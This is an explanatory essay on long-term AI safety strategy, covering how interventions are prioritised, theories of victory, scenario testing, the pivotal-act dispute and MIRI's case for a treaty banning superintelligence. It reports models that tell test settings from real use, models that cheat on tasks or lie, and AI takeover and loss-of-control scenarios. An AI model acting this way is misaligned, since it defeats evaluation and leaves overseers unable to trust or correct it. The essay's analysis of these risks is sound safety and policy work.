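# Strategic priorities for long-term AI safety and the policies that follow from them

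## How priorities among AI safety interventions are set

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, above all from systems more capable than today's. The researchers, funders, company staff and officials who work on it have limited time and money, and they disagree about what should come first. Some want a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems. Others want slower development, a lead for their own country, or better safety techniques. Each of these is an intervention, which is any action meant to lower the risk, such as a research programme, law, treaty or company practice.

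Much of the disagreement concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No system has yet reached that level. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Developers can usually correct a misaligned system that is weaker than they are, but they might be unable to correct a misaligned superintelligence. Researchers call that outcome loss of control.

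People worry about timing partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that progress before 2030 might "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI helps with AI research. That would leave less time for safety work at each step. Compute, the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI, matters to policy because chips are physical objects, which governments can track more easily than ideas.

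The worst outcomes fall into a category that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines this as a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the obvious case, but permanent worldwide tyranny could also count.

### Three things an intervention can improve

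The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple way to sort interventions. Picture AI capability as a single line. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" bear on whether that happens:

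- Safety progress extends the range. Research on controlling an AI system's motivations is an example.
- Risk evaluation locates the range and the frontier, and forecasts where the next step will put them. Developers do this when they test a model for dangerous capabilities before release.
- Capability restraint holds the frontier back when the range has not caught up. A legal limit on the compute available to a developer would do this.

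Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime (safety progress), a flashlight, though a weak one, to show where it is (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). These factors depend heavily on each other, because explorers who can stop but have no lamp never get through the cave, and even a good lamp is of little use if they cannot see where to point it.

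Current methods for detecting dangerous AI capabilities are weak. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which means that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) makes assessing loss-of-control risk a separate item on the research agenda.

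Setting priorities is harder when there are several developers. One careful company can stay inside its safety range while a rival does not, and each may take more risk out of fear that the other will pull ahead. Safety research can spread to everyone through publication, but restraint protects the world only if the other developers near the frontier hold back too. This is why many arguments over priorities become arguments about politics.

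### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Sorting interventions does not rank them. For ranking, many people in the field borrow a test from philanthropy. The funder Coefficient Giving created it, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours developed it into a formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the value of an extra unit of effort into three parts. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort now going into it. Neglectedness depends on how small that current effort is. The parts multiply:

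good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional rise in effort) × (proportional rise in effort per extra dollar)

The formula works because its intermediate terms cancel. It also shows why neglectedness matters. One more researcher doubles a field of one but barely changes a field of ten thousand, so if returns diminish in the usual way, that researcher achieves more in the smaller field.

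The gaps can be very large, so 80,000 Hours scores each part on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. A field with 1,000 full-time staff scores 6 for neglectedness, and one with 10 staff scores 10. AI safety as a whole is no longer a tiny field. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd estimates that thousands of people work full time on reducing AI risk, while more than 100,000 work to bring advanced AI sooner. But he counts only tens of people worldwide in some parts of the field, such as the study of how society should treat digital minds.

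Tractability is the hardest part to score because it requires a forecast rather than a count. Treaties fit this test badly because years of preparation may achieve nothing until the necessary governments sign, and then achieve a great deal at once. 80,000 Hours handles such cases by using expected values, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. This rule is reasonable, but it makes the score depend almost entirely on the estimated probability of success.

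The result also depends on how broadly people define each problem. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones because whoever defines them can pick out the promising part. "Methods for checking a chip agreement" will look better than "AI governance" for this reason alone. 80,000 Hours considers the comparison between two problems close if their scores differ by three points or less, and three points is a factor of about thirty.

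### The order in which technologies arrive

Another approach sets priorities by the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom doubted in 2002 that anyone could permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and for some technologies a single breach of a ban would be fatal. He argued that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. He proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy he called differential technological development. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

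Applied to AI, the principle seems to imply that alignment research should run ahead of capability, and many people now use it that way. In 2002, however, Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of technologies to hurry. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other threats, especially self-replicating nanotechnology, by shortening the period in which weapons existed and defences did not.

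So the principle does not settle the order by itself. People who think superintelligence will be about as dangerous whenever it comes, and that other threats are pressing, have a reason to hurry, while those who think the danger shrinks with each year of preparation have a reason to wait. Bostrom's doubt about bans applied most strongly to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories, whereas frontier AI currently needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, as Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

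### Why the long term weighs so heavily

Existential risks score so high on scale because of the number of people who might live later. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives a deliberately modest estimate. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. On these assumptions, almost any reduction in existential risk does more expected good than almost any ordinary good deed.

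The main objection is that such estimates are fragile. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) points out that Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years. To have even a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to reduce the risk to about two in a million per century. Many of the people who make these arguments put the risk in this century at 15 to 20%. The "tiny" reduction therefore requires cutting the risk per century by a factor of roughly a hundred thousand and keeping it that low, even in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

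Thorstad's second point is that reducing any single existential risk is worth less when total risk is higher, because the other dangers remain. He starts from an earlier estimate for a $250 billion programme that cuts biological risk by 1%. One version of that estimate put the cost at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. At a constant 20% per century, humanity lasts about five centuries on average, so avoiding one disaster does not secure a billion more years. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost falls back to roughly the original estimate.

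(His third point is about population, which standard demographic models give a significant chance of falling well below a billion.)

One reply, which Thorstad mentions but mostly sets aside, is that risk may be high now but soon fall to a permanently low level. If so, getting through the present period would secure a very long future. This may be right, but the case for an intervention would then depend on whether the world would be durably safe afterwards, not just on whether the intervention averted one disaster.

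Astronomical estimates of the future's value matter less to priorities among AI safety interventions than one might expect. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million present lives in expectation, without counting future generations. When two interventions reduce the same risk, the value of the future multiplies the benefits of both by the same amount, so it does not determine whether a donor funds treaty preparation or alignment research, though it may determine whether the donor funds AI safety or malaria nets.

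The value of the future does not cancel out of a comparison between interventions if they would lead to different kinds of future. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, an essay against making survival the only goal, gives the example of a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but locks in authoritarian control, which makes all later civilisation 5% less valuable. Removing the risk raises the expected value of the future by only about 1%, so the overall effect is a loss. Anyone who proposes centralising control of AI for safety has to account for this kind of trade-off.

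The probabilities used in comparisons within AI safety remain unreliable. Bostrom concedes that typical estimates of existential risk "rely heavily on subjective judgment", and 80,000 Hours warns that different assumptions can greatly alter its results. Policymakers who wait for better numbers may leave society exposed, but those who act early may entrench measures that do not work, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

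### An illustration

The ranking of two projects can depend on a political forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. A funder can pay for only one of two projects that cost the same. Treaty groundwork would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, but only if the major states cooperate. Technical work would cut it by 3 points, but only if they do not. If *p* is the chance of cooperation, the expected reduction in risk is 20*p* points from the treaty work and 3(1 − *p*) points from the technical work.

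| Chance that states cooperate | Treaty groundwork (points) | Technical work (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 13% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 15% | 3.0 | 2.55 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 1.5 |

The two are equal when 20*p* = 3(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 3/23, or about 13%. Two funders who agree completely on how AI works and how hard alignment is could still back different projects because one puts the chance of cooperation at 10% and the other at 15%, a finer distinction than anyone can make when forecasting diplomacy.

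The switching point depends on the guesses. If the treaty would cut risk by 10 points rather than 20, the switching point moves to about 23%. If technical work helped by 3 points whether or not states cooperated, it would be 15%. By the standard that 80,000 Hours uses for whole problem areas, every row of the table is a close call, which is some reason for a large community to spread its effort. The chance of cooperation could also change, since groundwork or a frightening accident might raise it.

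In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by how much political will they require. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. He still recommends working mainly on the plans that need less political will, including one that a small team inside an AI company could carry out, because he thinks the conditions for those plans are more likely.

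Such judgements have led to five positions. Advocates of prohibition want a treaty that bans the development of superintelligence, since they do not expect anyone to learn how to control it in time. Those who favour a negotiated slowdown think that the United States and China could agree to move more slowly and verify each other's compliance. A third group would slow development through company commitments and national law, which do not require a rival's agreement. A fourth group puts national advantage and deterrence first. They expect rivals to race, and would rather rely on a lead or the threat of sabotage than on promises. A fifth group, including Todd, gives priority to safety work that is useful whether or not governments reach a deal.

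## What counts as success and how plans are tested

The five positions differ in their goals as well as their methods. People who work on AI governance (the laws, institutions and company rules that steer AI development) use "endgame" for the situation a plan should finally produce, in which AI no longer threatens humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Possible endgames include a ban on superintelligence that holds for centuries and a world in which defences against dangerous AI stay reliably ahead of attacks.

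The choice of endgame affects what governments should do now. They could probably enforce a ten-year ban on superintelligence by monitoring large data centres, but they would also need to fund a great deal of alignment research, because the ban fails if nobody uses the time. A permanent ban could start from the same treaty, but it fails if enforcement ever lapses. It also needs much more control, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that any given capability requires. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor small clusters of chips, or even personal computers.

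### Theories of victory

Much of the writing on AI risk describes threats, such as loss of control or the use of AI to make weapons. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, wants more work on theories of victory, which describe a safe end state and a plausible route to it. The group argues that it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than one that avoids many. It also worries that people who want to reduce the risk are working against each other without noticing. For example, a campaign to give one country a lead in AI could undermine a campaign for a treaty.

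The group sets conditions for both the end state and the route to it. The end state has to provide existential security, meaning that existential risk is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to plan the future. Nuclear deterrence doesn't meet this standard because, although nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, it works only as long as the leaders of nuclear states behave rationally. The end state should also keep humanity's options open, which excludes even a perfectly safe dictatorship. The route has to be plausible, so it can't depend on persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow. It also has to specify what people should do, so hoping that progress stalls by itself doesn't qualify.

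The group examines three candidates, starting with an indefinite moratorium, in which states agree to stop AI development beyond a set threshold. This leaves options open because governments could lift the ban once they knew how to proceed safely. But a moratorium would be hard to sustain because, unlike nuclear weapons, AI has enormous civilian value, and a state that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Efforts to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons have largely worked since the Cold War, while disarmament has gone less well.

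Another candidate is an "AI leviathan", meaning a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that could stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Shortly after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell similarly proposed that the United States use its nuclear monopoly to impose disarmament on other countries. A leviathan would solve the enforcement problem, but somebody would have to align it first, and any mistakes in its design might be permanent. Keeping people in charge of it would allow corrections, but malicious people could then seize control of it.

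The group says a leviathan is not worth building when the chance that it has bad goals is greater than the chance that a moratorium succeeds without it. This rule looks wrong because it would rule out a leviathan with a 30% chance of bad goals if a moratorium without one had a 10% chance of success, even though the leviathan might succeed up to 70% of the time. A better rule would compare the two chances of success and how bad each failure would be.

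The last candidate, defensive acceleration, builds on Bostrom's differential technological development and aims to give defence a lasting advantage. Companies often have little commercial reason to favour protective technologies, and people cannot always tell in advance whether a new technology will be protective or dangerous. If the plan also requires states to hold back dangerous work, it faces the same problem as a moratorium. The group suggests that it may work better as an addition to another theory than on its own.

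None of the three theories is clearly best. For now the group prefers interventions that would help with several of them, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and building up the organisations that govern AI. If few such interventions exist, it would concentrate on one theory or a few compatible ones.

### Permanent safety or a safe pause

The philosopher Toby Ord popularised the term existential security in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security* quotes his description of it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The requirement that risk stay low is very demanding. If humanity reduced existential risk to 1% per century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century (to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on), the risks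 of all future centuries would add up to 10%, and humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

The risk does not strictly have to keep falling. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. But that annual risk is far lower than anyone expects to achieve soon.

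Convergence Analysis also warns against settling for a low but constant risk, since 1% per year amounts to about 63% over a century. But its numerical standard, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is much looser than Ord's. With an expected time of 1,000 years and a constant risk, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% per century, ten times the level Ord considers only a good start. The group accepts that it may be best to pursue a less durable end state first, to buy time for a more durable one. That seems reasonable, but a plan that aims only for a safe pause also needs an account of how the pause will end.

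In Ord's view, existential security would give humanity "room to breathe" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*), and people could then decide what they want the future to be before doing anything irreversible. Ord calls this period the Long Reflection. Estimates in *Long reflection* of how long it should last range from centuries to perhaps a million years. An aligned superintelligence might do much of the thinking far faster, but people would then have to decide early how far to trust its conclusions.

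### One authority or many

Lasting safety might require an authority that nobody can overrule. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its territory. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise leaves people alone, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. He thinks it more likely than not that some kind of singleton will eventually form.

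A singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. The danger, as Bostrom puts it, is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single country adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

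An AI leviathan would be a singleton by this definition, but a treaty organisation that could only inspect chips would not, because states would keep their other powers. A permanent ban that had to cover personal computers would need a much stronger enforcer, so supporters of such a ban should say how they would limit the enforcer's power. Those who prefer many centres of power avoid Bostrom's problem, but they have to explain why competition between those centres would not gradually undo any safety the world had achieved.

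### Avoiding catastrophe or reaching something good

Existential security only keeps a good future possible. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people also need a positive goal. He proposes "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on course for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection, which he and Ord promoted, is one version of it. MacAskill thinks societies can choose a good intermediate state without knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help.

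Aiming for viatopia is a middle course between two older approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim straight for it, but MacAskill thinks past utopias look terrible to later generations and that ours would too. Others prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has more sympathy for this approach, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, so people will need some way to rank them. Viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also have institutions that help better arguments win over time.

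MacAskill calls this list provisional, and it does not yet provide a ranking. One of the essay's examples is whether to speed up AI for cures and abundance or slow it down for safety. The list includes both wealth and low risk, so it does not settle that choice.

MacAskill's case for looking beyond survival is partly numerical. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, raising the value of the future, given survival, from 10% to 12.5% of its potential does as much good as making survival certain. These figures fit an 80% chance of survival. The expected value is then 8% of the potential (0.8 × 10%), and it rises to 10% either if survival becomes certain or if the value given survival rises to 12.5%. The 10% is a guess, because nobody can measure how close a surviving world would come to its potential. MacAskill accepts that it is much less clear how to improve the long-term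 future than how to help humanity survive, and he considers this the strongest objection to the argument.

### Work that has to wait

Some safety work cannot be done in advance, whatever the endgame. Steven Byrnes's *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023) discusses the work that remains in the last moments before, or even after, developers are running AI that could get irreversibly out of control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) For example, nobody can check a program for bugs before it is written. Byrnes thinks everyone accepts that some work has to wait, but that some people draw bad conclusions from it.

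One argument is that developers should reach the endgame quickly so that the important research can start. Byrnes compares this to having all the safety researchers hibernate for several years and then go back to work. It would be better for them to spend those years on problems they can already study, and then do the late work as well. After a commenter doubted that many people believed this simple argument, Byrnes revised the essay to give more space to a better one, which holds that an early endgame is safer because less spare compute will have built up, so AI will improve more gradually. Byrnes replies that this requires guessing which obstacles developers will meet and in what order.

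Another commenter made a stronger case for haste. If AI systems come to do most research, the share that goes to safety will depend on which companies are ahead. With three leading companies, one of them focused on safety, about a third of the automated research might go to alignment. Two years later there might be eight leading companies, still only one focused on safety, and the share might be an eighth. But the argument works only if those AI systems are safe enough to use and good enough to solve hard alignment problems, and much of the dispute is about whether they will be.

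The other bad conclusion is that funders should save their money for later researchers, who will know more. Byrnes agrees that they will know more but expects them to have very little time, because a less careful developer may be about to deploy a system. Ten times as many people cannot do conceptual research ten times as fast, and it takes years to build tools, train newcomers and persuade sceptics. Researchers who can see a failure may still not know how to fix it, or may find they need to start again with a different kind of AI. Very fast AI researchers would ease some of these limits, but they probably wouldn't speed up persuasion.

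### Testing a plan against several futures

Planners do not know how much time they have or how hard alignment will be, and forecasts have not settled either question. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which skilled forecasters and subject experts debated existential risks for months, with incentives to persuade each other, and still disagreed about AI. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends scenario planning, which means testing a strategy against several possible futures instead of relying on a single prediction.

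The method starts with strategic parameters, the features of the world that decide whether a strategy works. Examples are the time left until AGI, the speed of progress after that, and the difficulty of alignment. Planners choose a few possible values for each parameter, combine them into scenarios, and assess how the strategy does in each. The group's example combines three dates for AGI with three levels of alignment difficulty to make nine scenarios. The table applies those scenarios to an invented strategy, an alignment research programme that needs ten years to produce results.

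| Difficulty of alignment | AGI in about 5 years | AGI in about 20 years | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Too late, but not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Intermediate | Too late | Succeeds | Succeeds before anyone needs it |
| Extremely hard | Too late | Fails, but gives evidence of the difficulty | Fails, but gives evidence of the difficulty |

The programme makes a decisive difference in only one of the nine scenarios, or two if AGI eventually arrives under business as usual. That could still justify the programme if those scenarios are likely, so the method helps planners see which forecasts matter most. It also shows how parameters interact. For example, people who generally prefer AGI to come later might prefer it sooner if they knew alignment was easy, because AGI's benefits would arrive earlier.

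The number of scenarios grows very quickly as parameters are added. One study that the group reviews has 14 parameters, which produce more than 15 million combinations. Its researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of the answers. Four scenarios are manageable, but this method relies again on the expert forecasts that scenario planning was supposed to make less important.

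Governments use simpler versions of these tests. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six major uncertainties into five stories about AI in 2030. The stories leave out any policy response by the British government so that officials can add a policy and consider what would change.

### Testing a plan by writing the story

Scenario planning can show that a plan works under certain conditions without showing how it works. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a way to test the how. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a race to superintelligence. In scenario scrutiny, the person proposing a policy writes a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, asking at each point what happens next and whether every company and government is doing what best serves its interests.

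The group thinks this exposes several common faults. Some proposals, such as calls for "democratic" AI development, may have little content beyond an appealing word. Some rely on a bad analogy, such as proposals to retrain workers for new jobs that AGI could also do. Others stop too early. For example, people who want to beat China to AGI often do not say what the United States would do with a one-year lead. A proposal may also assume that someone will ignore their own incentives, contradict its author's other predictions, or miss the main problem.

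The group uses legal liability as an example of missing the main problem. Suppose that Congress makes AI developers strictly liable, so that they must pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they were careful. The test might go like this:

1. The writer sets the scene. It is 2027, and a leading American company is using a new AI internally to make its research 50 times faster. The company does not know whether the AI is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind.
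2. The writer asks what the company does next. If it keeps using the AI, it could lose control of it. If it shuts the AI down, the competitor takes the lead.
3. The writer looks for the law's effect on that decision. The law may have prevented some risky product releases earlier. But the company has not released this AI, so there are no injured customers to sue, and if the AI takes over there may be no courts either. The Chinese competitor is outside the law's reach.
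4. The writer changes an assumption. If the main danger is that criminals will misuse AI products, then victims and courts survive, the company expects to pay damages, and it has a reason to be more careful.
5. The writer revises the proposal. Liability could stay as a measure against misuse, but the race needs something else, such as rules on the internal use of AI and some way to restrain the competitor.

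The result depends on the opening scene, so someone who thinks a race is unlikely could reasonably reject it. But they would then be disagreeing about how likely the scene is, which is easier to discuss than whether liability is good in general. The group also accepts that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. For such a policy, the author should ask how much the most likely story has to change before the policy makes a difference.

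The group has used the test on its own work. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology that did not yet exist. It went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology at an earlier point in the story, which changed what it recommended doing first. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its preferred plan, an international deal to slow the race, as a full scenario. *AI 2040* does not predict that governments will adopt the plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did.

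A plan that passes this test could still be bad. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has only a 35% chance. Yet the AI Futures Project itself warns that people tend to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) notes that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to fix on an early estimate and never re-examine it. The AI Futures Project responds by writing several scenarios with different starting points.

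A reader of the group's essay raised the further problem that leaders often act from pride or impulse rather than national interest. The group allows for such behaviour but wants the author to state the reason for it. That requirement is fair, although a story about a proud or erratic leader is much harder to check than one in which everyone follows their incentives.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

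One objection to endgame thinking is that it leads people towards drastic plans and makes them overconfident in those plans. The best-known example is the "pivotal act", a term from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for one decisive intervention that secures a good outcome or makes it far more likely. Yudkowsky argues that building a safe AI is not enough if another company can build an unsafe one six months later. He thinks something has to stop that company, and that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to do it. His example of a strong enough act is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

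The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe version if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first company with a safe AGI should therefore use it to shut down the others by force. He argues that the intention would do harm years before the company acted. Rival companies would hear of it from departing staff, fear for their own safety, and race harder. The company would have to hire people willing to attack others, and these people would probably distrust outsiders and eventually each other. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

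Critch thinks the company could instead build support for regulation by showing influential outsiders what its systems can do. He accepts that humanity may need a way to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but does not want AGI companies to plan it.

*Pivotal acts means something specific* makes a different criticism, that the idea replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one. People can easily picture tiny robots destroying every GPU, which makes the plan seem more manageable than it is. The paper challenges readers to name any pivotal act from the past three billion years.

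Defenders of pivotal acts reply that critics must compare them with real alternatives. One commenter on Critch's essay wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that people consider pivotal acts because they do not expect to persuade governments in time. In the discussion of *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch answers that such comparisons usually count the effects of the act but not those of preparing for it.

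Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, also from 2022, argues that many institutions could bring about a decisive change together. His example is a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware running a rogue AI. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts. Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

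Critch and Yudkowsky both use something close to scenario scrutiny. Critch works out how rivals would react to a company with a secret plan to shut them down, and Yudkowsky asks what Critch's network would have to do to a country that resisted. Critch's criticism is strong against a single company that plans to act by force, but it is not a reason to avoid describing an end state, and Critch describes one himself. Yudkowsky's reply applies to any plan that doesn't describe an end state, since nobody can work out what downsides such a plan would have, whether it is making progress, or whether it conflicts with other plans.

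Another commenter on Critch's first essay suggested treating the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could single-handedly align an almost infinitely capable AI would need no political support, and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no new technology. Neither case is realistic, so any real plan needs some of both abilities, and its supporters have to rely more on technology if they can expect less from governments.

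## The case for prohibiting superintelligence by treaty

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence ask more of governments than any other group does, because they expect the technical problem to stay unsolved for a long time. The most detailed case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. ControlAI, a campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, also wants a treaty.

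### Why supporters want a ban

The argument starts from how developers make AI. They use an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights what the system will do in a new situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point to the results in current models, which users can still trick into giving forbidden answers, and which sometimes cheat on tasks or lie despite their developers' efforts.

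Developers can still correct current models. The harder failures will probably appear only in systems strong enough to resist correction, so developers might not be able to recover from the first one. They would have to align such systems on the first attempt, using methods they had tested only on weaker ones. They also can't predict before training which dangerous abilities a new system will have, so they can't plan to stop just before a system becomes dangerous. MIRI concludes that development has to stop well before that point, and in every country, since one uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them all.

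Supporters differ in how sure they are of disaster. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of disaster would be enough to justify a halt, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A risk of that size is a strong reason to consider drastic measures seriously, but it supports a treaty only if the treaty would remove much of the risk without creating comparable dangers.

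*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in Persuasion, argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a system that could overpower its security forces. A ban is enforceable for now because advanced AI depends on a few companies and the largest data centres are visible from space. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. But within a few years, better algorithms and chips might make superintelligence so cheap to build that nobody could monitor it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

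The precedents for such a treaty are mixed. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) points to the recovery of the ozone layer after countries acted together. But companies could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, while no safer product offers what developers hope to get from superintelligence. The June essay cites the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, but that reflects restraint in using weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from ever building it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

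### How long a ban would last

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want a prohibition that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump. The two conditions are easy to agree on partly because they are vague. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether they have been met.

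MIRI also wants a conditional halt, which it expects could last for decades, and it is more specific about what might end it. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions:

- Alignment researchers have a record of solving problems in their field over several years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
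- A cautious development project exists under worldwide monitoring.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further by announcing a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Miotti's June essay does not specify how long a ban should last or what would end it.

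The AI Futures Project uses the name Plan S for a halt much longer than the slowdown it prefers. The group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay it until 2040. Under MIRI's conditions, the halt would continue past 2040 if nobody had solved alignment by then.

Much of this disagreement is about whether AI could do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because systems capable enough to solve the problem would also be more dangerous to build. They accept that a pause of about five years might cut the risk substantially, but they think a treaty should allow for a long halt, since leaders could shorten it later if alignment turned out to be easier than expected.

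### MIRI's four scenarios

In its research agenda, MIRI compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control development everywhere else. Light-Touch continues the present approach, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to attack rival AI projects. MIRI rates the risks as follows:

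| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means that a harmful political order, or a harmful set of values, becomes permanent.

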